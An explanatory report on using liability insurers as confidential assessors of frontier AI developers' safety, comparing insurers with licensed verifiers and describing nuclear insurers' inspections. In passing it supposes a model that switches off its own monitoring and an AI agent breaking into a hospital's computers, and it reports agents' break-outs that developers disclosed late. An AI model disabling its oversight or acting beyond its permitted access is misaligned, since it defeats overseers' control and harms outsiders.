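# Insurers as confidential assessors of AI developers' safety

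## Why an insurer might judge a developer's safety

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, build the safeguards, and decide when a model is safe enough to use or sell. People outside know only what the companies choose to tell them. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), nobody can independently tell a developer with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre ones, because the organisations that build the models also decide what counts as a pass. Boeing, by contrast, would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural fault may fly.

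Publishing a full record of safety tests can teach competitors how a developer trains its models and show criminals which safeguards fail. A developer may therefore have honest reasons for secrecy, but a careless developer can give the same reasons. Outsiders must then either trust the developer's safety claims or find someone credible to examine the evidence in private.

An insurer is one candidate for judging a developer's safety because it can ask to see how the developer works before agreeing to cover harm the developer may cause, and it loses money if it judges badly. If outsiders learn the price and terms the insurer offered, they learn something about the risk without seeing the evidence.

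### How liability insurance works

Liability insurance pays for harm that the buyer does to other people. Suppose a small firm stores solvents beside a row of shops. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of a fire that would do $20 million of damage to the shops, and the law would make the firm pay for it. The firm buys a policy from an insurer for a yearly price, called the premium. If there is a fire, the insurer pays the shopkeepers. Before agreeing to sell the policy, the insurer examines the risk, decides whether to accept it, and sets the price and terms. This process is called underwriting.

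Those terms determine how much the shopkeepers can count on. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the limit is $10 million and the damage is $20 million, the firm owes the other $10 million. An exclusion is a kind of loss the policy doesn't cover. If the policy excludes fires that start in unlicensed tanks, the insurer pays nothing for such a fire.

The insurer has a problem of its own. If it covers 200 such firms in different towns for the full $20 million each, it should expect about two fires a year and $40 million in claims, but a year with six fires would cost it $120 million. Insurers therefore buy insurance themselves, called reinsurance, and pass part of their losses to another company. Even so, there is a ceiling on the total loss that insurers are willing and able to cover, which the trade calls capacity. Available capital sets the ceiling, as Trout (2026), in *Healthy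 Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, explains, and volatile losses use capacity up faster because insurers must hold bigger reserves against them. (Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, though he says he finished the research before joining.)

Suppose instead that the firm has only $5 million in assets. It is then judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Without insurance, a fire costs the firm at most $5 million, so its expected loss is $50,000 a year, while the expected harm to the shops is $200,000. Sprinklers at $80,000 a year would halve the chance of a fire. They would save the shops $100,000 a year on average, which is more than they cost, but they would save the firm only $25,000, so the firm does not install them.

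Insurance can weaken the firm's incentive to take care even further. If the premium is the same whatever the firm does, sprinklers save it nothing. This weakening of the incentive when somebody else bears the loss is called moral hazard. An insurer can instead strengthen the incentive by charging safer firms less. Suppose it covers the full $20 million and charges $250,000 without sprinklers but $150,000 with them. The firm then saves $100,000 by spending $80,000, so it installs them. But a firm with only $50,000 a year at stake has little reason to pay either premium, and will probably stay uninsured unless a law or a customer requires cover.

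### Insurers as private regulators

The sprinkler discount is central to a claim that the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) and in a shorter version for the Cato Institute. They argue that private insurers can regulate safety, sometimes better than government, because insurers have better information and a stronger incentive to use it well. An insurer that sets the wrong premium loses profit and may go out of business, whereas an agency that sets a poor standard does not pay for the accidents that follow. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can also require it, charge less and win customers. Once a customer has paid, the insurer gains from every accident avoided.

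Ben-Shahar and Logue go through the tools insurers use:

- Premiums that vary with the customer's precautions and its record of past losses.
- Application forms and inspections. Pollution insurers, for instance, send engineers to see how a landfill operator builds its site and disposes of waste.
- Coaching. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warnings, often for manufacturers that know what precautions they take but not how much risk each one removes.
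- Safety codes and research, such as fire codes and the crash ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund.
- The handling of claims, where the insurer investigates what happened and may refuse to pay a customer that misled it.

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* sorts much the same activities into seven categories and adds dealings with public regulators.

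An insurer that can refuse claims can leave most of its checking until after a loss. Checking every application thoroughly is expensive, and Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a cheaper method in which the insurer accepts the answers as true unless something looks wrong, and investigates closely only those customers that later make a claim. The risk of refusal gives applicants a reason to be honest. That may be enough for house fires, but the neighbours learn very little about the risk before a fire. A policy on a frontier developer would reassure outsiders only if the insurer had done its checking in advance.

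Supporters of the claim have good historical examples. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, begins with the mutual (customer-owned) fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick. It then turns to electrical testing and car safety, and credits insurers with contributing to a 90 per cent fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. It does not say how large the contribution was, and Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, so they have a business interest in the question.

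The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, writing in 2022, think this idea is too optimistic. Their main point is that an insurer that reduces the carelessness its own policy caused has only limited the damage. If the solvent firm has $50 million in assets, then without insurance it would bear the whole $20 million loss itself. Sprinklers would save it $100,000 a year, so it would install them unprompted. A flat premium removes that incentive and a discount for sprinklers restores it, which leaves the shops exactly as safe as they were before anybody bought a policy.

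Trout (2025) accepts this test in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He counts only a "net regulatory effect", meaning a reduction in harm compared with a world that has markets, lawsuits and self-interest but no insurance. He also accepts many of the critics' examples, such as insurers that underprice risk to win market share or help customers hide information from courts. But he argues that insurance can help where the customer's incentives were already bad, and he finds several such distortions among frontier developers. They could cause more harm than they can pay for, and they are racing for market share. Each pays the full cost of its safety research while rivals share the benefit. Young companies with confident founders also tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

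Trout infers most of that from economic theory and other industries, and does not measure how careless any particular developer is. The first item is the hardest to dispute, because it depends only on an accident being large enough. It puts the developers in the same position as the solvent firm with $5 million, where an insurer can add something if it actually does the work.

### The insurers that stopped looking

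Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders sue the people who run a company, and nearly all American public companies buy it. Economists had good reason to expect D&O insurers to closely supervise the companies they cover. To see whether they did, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed forty-one people in the trade between late 2004 and early 2006, including twenty-one underwriters from fourteen insurers.

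Baker and Griffith (2007), in *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, report that underwriters of directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance inquired in detail into how each company governed itself before selling it a policy. The underwriters cared less about formal structures than about "culture" and "character", and they tried to charge worse-run companies more. But Baker and Griffith (2007), in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, found that D&O insurers neither monitored the company during the life of the policy nor controlled the cost of its defence once somebody sued. They attribute this at least partly to the fact that managers choose the policy, buy it with shareholders' money, and like protection that comes without supervision.

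Baker and Griffith acknowledge that such interviews cannot establish how common a practice is, but people in the business broadly agreed with their description. A viewpoint article in Insurance Journal (2007) rejected the idea that D&O cover encourages misconduct, since managers still fear prosecutors and disgrace. It said insurers demand so little partly because a company will go elsewhere if one insurer makes it "jump through hoops" and ten others do not. Supervision also needs expensive staff, and its benefit is harder to prove than a sprinkler's because a well-governed company can still get sued. The D&O Diary (2006), a blog on this trade, reported that thoughtful outsiders repeatedly asked why D&O insurers do not attach conditions to their cover, as banks do to their loans. The D&O Diary (2020) later discussed work by a Professor Verstein, who found that D&O insurers still did not require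 the preventive measures that insurers in many other lines insist on.

D&O insurers may make an exception for climate risk. Miazad (2024), who also relied on interviews, reports that they have begun to monitor how companies govern this risk, and argues that they do so because it threatens the insurance industry's own finances. Nuclear insurers, who face very large losses from a single accident, inspect the plants they cover.

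A frontier developer resembles both kinds of customer. It is a large buyer whose managers would prefer an undemanding insurer, and the value of its safety practices is much harder to demonstrate than that of a sprinkler. But one bad accident could ruin its insurer. If the D&O pattern prevails, the insurer would examine the developer seriously once a year and then not monitor it while it trained its next model.

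### An insurer or a paid auditor

Most of the legislative proposals assign the confidential assessment to an independent verification organisation (IVO) instead of an insurer. An IVO is a private auditor that the government licenses and the developer hires. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require IVO assessments of the very largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years.

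Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, objects to developers hiring the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that assess them. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares IVOs with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities shopped around for favorable ratings, and the agencies competed by being lenient. An IVO that needs a developer's repeat business has the same incentive. Weil would have the law require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers verify the developers' safety.

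In Weil's scheme, the developer chooses and pays its insurer, just as it would an auditor. But an insurer that passes a dangerous developer has to pay the victims, whereas an auditor that does so may later lose its reputation, and perhaps its licence, if someone can show that it was at fault. A lenient insurer can still attract customers with a low premium, but it then has to pay their claims. Its money also stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, which gives it a reason to keep monitoring the developer, though D&O insurers have always had this reason too.

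Weil draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing body that fire insurers backed from 1894 because badly made electrical goods were burning down buildings they had insured. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product such as a toaster are usually the ones it would injure, so they want honest testing. With frontier AI, much of the risk falls on strangers. A model that breaks into another company's computers may not harm its own user, and in that case customer demand does little to keep a paid tester honest.

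The policy limit caps the insurer's stake, though. Under a $100 million limit, the insurer pays the same amount whether an accident costs $100 million or $100 billion, and reinsurers may cover part of that. Weil concedes that for extreme and very unlikely catastrophes, insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, and the premium would hardly reflect the danger.

The licensed verifier has the better case on catastrophic risk, which is its whole job. The bill defines that risk as a model materially contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion or more in property damage, in one incident. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend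 work on the model. An insurer can cancel the policy, but that stops a developer only if the law forbids it to operate uninsured. A verifier is also supposed to judge the danger itself, while a liability insurer is concerned with what its customer will have to pay. Trout admits that an insurer will sometimes find lawyers a better investment than safety, and that cyber insurers have at times acted on this.

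In response to the concern about leniency, Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted the verifier model, stresses that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves inadequate, and that competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for a new law. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, which the bill would bind, supported the audit requirement but had not endorsed the whole bill.

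Weil replies that a government would need expertise to tell a good verifier from a lax one, and people proposed verifiers because governments lack that expertise. This is a strong objection, but it partly applies to his own plan. For extreme risks, he wants public oversight to continue, and he wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. That oversight takes expertise too. Disclosure also reduces the privacy that might make a developer willing to open its files to an insurer, unless the insurer publishes only its conclusions and keeps the evidence confidential.

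The two models can also be combined. Weil points out that an insurer could hire an independent firm to do the evaluation. The same specialists might then run the same tests as under the FRONTIER Act, but they would report to a company that loses money if they are wrong.

### Seeing, pricing and paying

Whether an insurer could do this job for a frontier developer depends on whether it can get enough information, price the risk, and bear the loss. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the lack of information the most fundamental failure in the present market, since insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the controls that customers claim to have exist. That complaint concerns companies that use AI, and a developer has more to hide. An insurer may also struggle to price the risk,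 because the accidents that matter most have never happened. As for bearing the loss, Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more, and accepts that no private pool of capital could pay for it.

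## What an insurer gets to see and what stays confidential

An insurer cannot compel a developer to show it anything before selling it a policy. A developer that dislikes a question can decline to answer and go without cover. The insurer is protected by the legal remedies it has if the developer's account later proves false or incomplete. British and American law differ on these remedies, and either could govern an American developer's policy, because large and unusual risks are often insured in the London market.

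### The application

In Britain, a business must volunteer information to its insurer before the contract begins. The Insurance Act 2015 requires a "fair presentation of the risk", a rule that took effect in August 2016, according to *The Insurance Act 2015*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys. The business must disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know or, failing that, enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision on whether to take the risk or on what terms. The business's statements of fact must be substantially correct, and it must hold its stated beliefs in good faith.

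The phrase "ought to know" matters in a large laboratory because the Act covers what a reasonable search would have revealed, as well as what senior managers and the people who arrange the insurance know. Suppose a safety team has told nobody senior that a model sometimes switches off its own monitoring. The chief executive's ignorance does not excuse the developer if a reasonable search would have found the team's report. The developer also cannot bury the finding in a million pages of test logs, because the presentation has to be reasonably clear and accessible. According to the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer may need to ask follow-up questions. Everything it receives before the contract begins counts as part of the presentation.

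What the insurer can do about a breach depends on the reason for it. After a deliberate or reckless breach it can treat the policy as if it had never existed, refuse all claims and keep the premium. After an honest mistake it can cancel from the start only if it would have refused the risk altogether, and it must then return the premium. If it would simply have charged more, it pays a reduced share of the claim:

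payment = claim × (premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged)

Suppose the developer with the monitoring problem pays £2 million for £50 million of cover, but the insurer would have charged £5 million had it known about the problem. On a £50 million loss, the insurer pays two-fifths, or £20 million. Wynter and Harrison (2015) explain in *The Insurance Act 2015*, a barristers' briefing, that these proportionate remedies partly replace the older one, which let the insurer avoid the whole policy.

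Most American states put more of the burden on the insurer. Outside marine insurance, an applicant generally has to answer the insurer's questions truthfully but need not volunteer other facts unless it hides them in bad faith. An underwriter who has never heard of a model disabling its monitoring will not ask about it. If an answer proves false, the insurer may seek rescission, which cancels the policy from its first day. The test for rescission varies by state. In Illinois, the false statement must appear in the policy or the written application. The applicant must also have intended to deceive, or the statement must have materially affected the insurer's acceptance of the risk or the hazard it took on, so an innocent mistake can be enough.

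An Illinois electronics manufacturer, International Control Services (ICS), lost its cover this way. In March 2022 its president signed an application to the insurer Travelers for cyber insurance and a statement that the firm used multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity beyond a password. Cyber insurers had increasingly demanded this since the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, according to JD Supra (2022). Insurance Journal reported that the policy began on 4 April. Ransomware hit the firm in May, apparently for the second time in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Travelers then investigated and alleged that ICS had protected only its firewall with multi-factor authentication, not its servers, according to another law firm, Browne Jacobson.

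Travelers refused the claim on the $1 million policy and sued on 6 July. It asked the court to declare that it owed ICS nothing for any loss under the policy, including the ransomware attack, according to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Health Care* (2022). The court entered judgment for Travelers on 26 August, after ICS agreed to rescind the policy, according to Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*. No judge decided whether the statement was false or whether it mattered, so the case has little value as precedent. It is better evidence of how insurers work, since Travelers had accepted a signed form and checked it only after the attack. Dark Reading's *Cyber insurers clamp down on clients' self-attestation of security controls* suggested that the dispute could change how far underwriters trust such forms.

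Rescission would do more damage in liability insurance. ICS was claiming for its own losses, but when an insurer rescinds a liability policy, the people the customer harmed also lose access to the insurer's money. If the solvent firm had lied about its tanks, the shopkeepers could lose their compensation. British motor insurance law largely prevents this by making the insurer compensate the injured even when the driver misled it. A law that required developers to carry insurance would need a similar rule, but the rule would weaken the threat that keeps applicants honest.

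### How an answer becomes a warranty

For a large or unusual risk, the underwriter also wants supporting documents. The interviewer in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* says underwriters now ask AI companies for bias-testing records, human oversight procedures, evaluation results and model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails.

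Suppose a developer's file contains the sentence "We test every model for dangerous abilities before our staff use it." If this is an ordinary representation, the insurer has a remedy only if the statement was material and was untrue when the developer made it. If it is a warranty, cover depends on the statement being exactly true, and sometimes on its staying true. Where it must stay true, the developer breaches the warranty if an engineer later starts using an untested model, even if the eventual accident involves a different model. A policy can turn a representation into a warranty by making the application part of the contract and having the applicant warrant everything in it.

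The British Act bans the clauses that used to do this wholesale. An insurer can still write a specific warranty into the policy, but a breach normally only suspends cover until the customer fixes it. The insurer also generally cannot rely on a breach that could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened. Businesses can agree to give up most of these protections if the policy makes that clear, but they cannot waive the ban. In the United States, the outcome depends on the policy wording and the state.

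David Halbreich, the lawyer interviewed, recovers money from insurers for policyholders. He advises customers to insist on wording under which a misstatement counts only if it was material and somebody knew it was false, affects only the people responsible, and never voids the whole policy. He also observes that a risk manager can vouch for a company's internal policies more easily than for whether staff follow them, and can limit the statement to personal knowledge.

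That advice is sensible, but it would leave the insurer of a frontier developer with much less information. The developers already publish their safety policies. Outsiders cannot see whether staff follow them when a release date is close, and the insurer could not learn this from a form signed on Halbreich's terms.

Interviews can help an insurer judge a developer's managers, and underwriters of directors' and officers' insurance already use them this way. In Britain, anything an executive tells the underwriter before the contract is made forms part of the developer's presentation of the risk. Under the Illinois statute, an insurer cannot rescind a policy over a spoken answer unless someone has written it into the application, and the developer's lawyers will edit the answer before it goes in.

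### Inspection, renewal and claims

The standard terms of American commercial policies let the insurer inspect the customer at any time, without obliging it to, and audit the customer's books during the policy and for up to three years afterwards. They also state that any inspection concerns only insurability and the premium, and that the insurer does not carry out safety inspections or vouch for conditions being safe. Insurers have reason to include this wording, since courts have sometimes held them liable to people hurt after a careless inspection. But an ordinary inspection clause therefore disclaims the assurance of safety that outsiders would want from an insurer's visit to an AI laboratory.

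The wording also fits premises better than software. An insurer that wanted to examine unreleased models would need the contract to name them, specify who runs the tests and on what notice, and give it access to the developer's existing test results. Some AI insurers do test models. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to a "de facto audit" of the technology. Applicants consent because they want the policy, and no law requires them to.

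Insurers usually learn less once the policy has begun. The British duty applies again when the parties renew or change the contract, but between those dates a customer has to report a new danger only if the policy requires it. A developer may train and deploy several models within a policy year. *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, by Hunton, a law firm that advises policyholders, notes that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Such a clause would help keep the insurer informed, because the developer has to report each new model or leave it uninsured.

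An insurer learns the most about a developer's safety after an accident, which is too late to protect the people harmed. The policy requires the developer to report the claim promptly and cooperate with the investigation or risk losing cover, so the insurer can ask for incident logs, internal messages and the engineers' account of what happened. Lawyers who run the investigation may still withhold the most useful report.

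### Who else reads the file

The underwriter is seldom the only person who reads a developer's submission. A broker prepares it and shows it to several insurers, including those that then decline. Where one insurer cannot take the whole risk, others share it. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models has a limit of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. At that limit, a $1 billion programme would need twenty insurers, and most of them would want to see at least a summary. Each may then buy reinsurance, and under British law an insurer that asks a reinsurer to share one particular risk must in turn give the reinsurer a fair presentation of it. Insurance regulators can also examine the file, although the law generally requires them to keep what they find confidential.

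Confidentiality agreements can forbid a recipient to pass documents on, restrict their use to underwriting, confine them to a room where nobody can copy them, and entitle the developer to damages or a court order if someone breaks the terms. They bind only those who sign, so the developer needs signatures from reinsurers and outside testers too. An agreement cannot make an underwriter forget one developer's safeguards when pricing a rival's policy. It also cannot override a court order to disclose the file or a regulator's legal power to demand it.

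Suppose one of a developer's AI agents damages a hospital's computers and the hospital sues in an American federal court. The developer must hand over any insurance policy that might pay the judgment, without waiting for a request. That rule does not cover the insurance application. To get the application or the insurer's notes, the hospital must show that they are relevant to its case and that its request is proportionate. It has a fair argument if the developer told the underwriter about the hazard that caused the damage, because this helps prove that the developer foresaw the harm. The judge can restrict the documents to lawyers and experts, but evidence used at trial usually becomes public. If the insurer and developer go to court over rescinding the policy, the underwriting file will almost certainly be disclosed, because the insurer has to prove what it would have done had it known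 the truth.

All this adds less exposure than developers might fear, because the hospital can demand the developer's own test records whether or not an insurer has seen them. But the insurance does create a clear summary of the main dangers, written by people trying to be complete, which a claimant's lawyer would find very useful.

Lawyer-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, such as a lawyer's memo on whether the developer would be liable for an agent's break-in, but not the underlying test results. In the United States, voluntarily showing the memo to an outsider usually waives the privilege against everyone. A developer could argue that it and the insurer share a common legal interest, but the argument is weak before the sale, when the two are bargaining over price, and stronger once the insurer is defending a claim. Documents that lawyers prepare for a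 lawsuit have a separate protection, which they keep unless the developer gives them to an adversary or makes it much easier for one to get them. English courts accept that someone can share a privileged document in confidence for a limited purpose without losing the privilege against everyone else.

The insurer can also press for privileged material. In 1991 the Supreme Court of Illinois held that a policyholder's duty to cooperate could require it to give insurers its lawyers' files from the lawsuits it wanted them to cover. Most courts elsewhere have declined to follow that ruling. A cautious developer would give the underwriter the facts of an incident but not its lawyers' opinions of them.

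### What the public learns

Outsiders usually learn only that a policy exists. A customer may ask for a certificate of insurance, but the standard American certificate lists the insurers, dates and limits and few of the exclusions. American insurers file many of their standard forms with state regulators, and Hunton cites a review that found 2,369 filed exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing shows what an insurer may exclude, but not whether a particular developer's policy contains that exclusion. Specialist policies are often not filed at all. Details can also come out in litigation, as those of the ICS firewall did when Travelers went to court.

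The Journal's article argues that a policy, even one that covers far less than the possible loss, shows that an outside party has assessed a risk and is willing to cover it. The Travelers case is a good reason to doubt that a policy shows the risk was assessed, and whether it shows willingness to cover the risk depends on what the policy excludes. Hunton reports that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. Alongside this, it notes that Anthropic admitted in its stock market listing papers that developers cannot fully control any given output. A frontier developer could truthfully announce that it had AI insurance even if the policy excluded its main products.

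A short public statement could fix much of this without releasing the evidence.

| Fact published | What outsiders could infer | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer, and the share of the loss it keeps after reinsurance | Who loses money if the assessment is wrong | Nothing about the developer's methods |
| Limit | How the stake compares with the possible harm | A sum for claimants to aim at |
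| Harms covered and excluded | Whether the cover reaches the dangers people fear | Roughly what worried the insurer |
| Conditions | Which precautions the developer has promised | Little if it names the precaution, a great deal if it gives thresholds or test questions |
| Dates, and models covered | Whether the assessment is current | Possibly the existence of an unreleased model |

A useful entry might read: "Insurer A covers Developer B until 31 December for up to $500 million of damage to outsiders' computers by B's models, released or not, and keeps $100 million of that risk itself. Deaths and injuries are excluded. An outside firm must test each model before staff use it." Readers would learn that the insurer has staked $100 million on its judgement and that the policy does not cover the risk to life, but criminals would not learn how to defeat the tests. The entry should also say whether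 the insurer tested the models or relied on answers to a form, because the other details would be the same in either case.

Of these facts, the exclusions are the most important to publish and probably the ones developers would most resist publishing. The condition needs careful drafting, because a list of the abilities that testers check also shows which ones they don't. Cancellation should be public too, though it wouldn't always indicate a safety problem, because cover can also end over price or an insurer's lack of capacity.

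Some laws already require similar disclosure. British employers must display a certificate that names their liability insurer and gives the dates of cover. New York requires a company that buys directors' and officers' insurance to tell its shareholders the insurer, the date, the cost and the positions covered. The company does not have to disclose the policy limit, so shareholders cannot tell whether the price was high for the amount of cover.

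### Whether privacy makes developers candid

The usual argument for confidential review is that people reveal more when the information cannot hurt them. The nuclear industry keeps its peer reviews secret for this reason. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that companies will hold back from Gold Eagle, a federal programme in which AI developers and others share newly found software vulnerabilities, if disclosure creates liability. Developers' conduct over the past year fits the argument. OpenAI and other firms disclosed break-outs by their AI agents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

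An insurer can promise to keep a developer's secrets from competitors, criminals and the press, but its job is to charge more when those secrets reveal greater risk. The developer in the earlier example would pay £5 million if it revealed its monitoring problem and £2 million if it hid it. If the true chance of a £50 million loss is 8 per cent a year, the cover is worth £4 million on average. Hiding the problem saves £3 million, but the developer forfeits the cover if the insurer proves deliberate concealment after a loss. Hiding therefore pays whenever the chance of discovery after a loss is below three in four. After a large accident, which would draw many investigators, the chance may well be higher than that.

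The developer that never looked is harder to deter. If it made an honest mistake, the British rule takes away only three-fifths of the payment. That loss averages £2.4 million a year, which is less than the £3 million the developer saved, even if the insurer always finds out. These figures leave out the fear of ruin and the damage to the company's reputation, both of which favour honesty, but the result is still worrying. Proportionate remedies are fairer to customers than the old law, but they also make it cheaper for a developer not to look.

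Writing problems down can also have a downside. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could make the voluntary safety accord that developers signed in September 2026 more enforceable. He said an insurer could, in some circumstances, use a safety issue reported internally under the accord to deny directors-and-officers cover. If executives believed him, some would deal with problems sooner, while others would prefer that staff raised them orally.

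Confidentiality is therefore likely to encourage developers to share technical detail they would happily show a trusted expert, but much less likely to encourage them to share facts that raise their premium. To learn those facts, the insurer needs its own tests and precise questions. It also needs permission to break confidentiality in an emergency, since an insurer generally has no duty to warn strangers about a danger in its files. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would put registered outside evaluators under a 72-hour reporting duty like the one in the FRONTIER Act. An insurance contract could contain the same exception to confidentiality, though some developers would then tell the insurer less.

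At a White House meeting on 12 November 2026, task force officials recommended that federal agencies ease their cyber liability policies to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). They urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. Eastland's source is an administration official who spoke anonymously because the meeting was private.

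The official statement, as CNA reported it, instead describes options to help providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, come forward about vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also describes relief for companies overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. It is thus unclear whether the developer whose model carried out the attack would benefit. Unlike a bank that reports a break-in as its victim, a developer that reports a break-in by its own agent is admitting fault.

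If developers are included, the recommendation reverses the task force's position of a month earlier. Its head, Jay Clayton, said in October that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the group was considering mandatory incident reports. There are also doubts about the no-blame approach in Australia, where Lawfare expects the treatment of liability to limit what the new Cyber Incident Review Board can achieve with its no-fault reviews.

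The recommendation advises agencies on their own enforcement and does not stop the hospital from suing. A developer could report an incident to the federal government without penalty and still face claims that its liability insurer would have to pay. At the next renewal, British law would require the developer to tell the insurer about the incident if a prudent insurer would think it material, whereas an American insurer would have to ask.

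## How nuclear insurers inspect power plants

In the United States, engineers who work for insurers inspect commercial nuclear reactors, and a separate industry body reviews how well staff run them. The public sees very little of what either finds. Both work alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors and can order a plant to shut down.

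### Two insurers and a review body

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sells liability cover for harm to people and property outside the plant. It is a pool, a group of insurers that share a risk too large for one of them. Insurers founded it in 1956, and the most it will pay for one site has since grown from $60 million to $500 million, according to its own history. Under the standard policy, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Energy Liability Policy (Facility Form)* (2022), each member is liable "severally and not jointly" for its own share. A member with 4 per cent of a $500 million policy can lose at most $20 million, even if another member fails. ANI is believed to be the only American seller of this cover, according to Palaia (2021), one of its vice-presidents.

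Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by electricity companies, insures the plant itself. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and only NEIL sells it, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025). The rating agency AM Best reports that after a bad year NEIL may charge each member an extra ten times its annual premium, and that members must have a good credit rating or put up collateral. NEIL had never made such a charge when AM Best wrote.

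Electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sells no insurance, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when a presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough. INPO sends experienced staff, some on loan from other plants, to judge how well a plant performs against standards higher than the NRC's. In 1991 it visited each plant about every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by Congress's auditors. INPO cannot fine an operator or close a reactor. In a slide presentation, its former head, the retired admiral James Ellis, said it relies instead on tough language, numerical grades, confidentiality, pressure from the rest of the industry, and insurance rates.

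### An inspection by American Nuclear Insurers

ANI starts examining a plant long before it produces electricity. In *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by the insurance broker WTW, ANI's Seth Breitmaier said that engineers, underwriters and claims staff review a new project together. Reviewing a site with an industrial past can take months, because ANI does not want to pay for contamination that predates its policy. ANI typically issues a $1 million policy during construction and follows the operator for years as it develops its safety programmes.

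The inspectors include engineers, people who have worked in nuclear operations, and health physicists, who specialise in protecting people from radiation. According to *Engineering for Safety*, by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), they inspect plants to reduce the insurers' risk and to gather information for setting the premium. Breitmaier described the aims as making a claim less likely and making sure ANI can defend itself if one comes.

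Both aims affect what the inspectors look at. For harm outside the plant, they check how the operator:

- measures the radioactive material it releases into air and water
- monitors groundwater
- prevents fires
- handles and ships radioactive waste
- prepares for an emergency

ANI covers claims by contract workers under a separate policy, and for these claims inspectors examine training, contamination control and records of each person's radiation dose. If a neighbour develops cancer and blames the plant, twenty years of reliable groundwater readings could show whether the plant's releases were large enough to be a plausible cause. The same readings would also reveal a leak early, so in this case evidence that helps the insurer's lawyers also protects the neighbours.

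Insurers' interests do not always match those of a plant's neighbours. Forbes (1980), in *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure*, explained that claims over workers' routine radiation exposure were becoming a more realistic source of loss for the insurance pools. ANI therefore had good reason to spend its inspectors' time on dose records, even though a major accident would do far more harm.

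Forbes, who worked for ANI, also wrote that its inspections concentrated on "programs and management areas" to complement the government's. Inspections of this kind can miss serious equipment problems. The NRC once ran special inspections of management controls, and a team visited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in July and August 1984. Equipment failures and operators' mistakes later disabled the plant's feedwater system, which supplies water to carry heat away. GAO reported that the NRC's management-focused inspections had not detected that such extensive failures were possible. The NRC then switched to inspections that follow one safety system from design through installation to testing. An insurer that reviewed only an AI developer's safety procedures could similarly miss a dangerous model.

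After a visit, ANI's engineers recommend changes that would make an accident less likely or less harmful. Breitmaier said that if the operator does not deal with a hazard properly, ANI may decline to insure the site or change its engineering rating factor. This factor adjusts the site's premium to reflect the engineers' judgement. The premium also depends on other things, including how many people live nearby.

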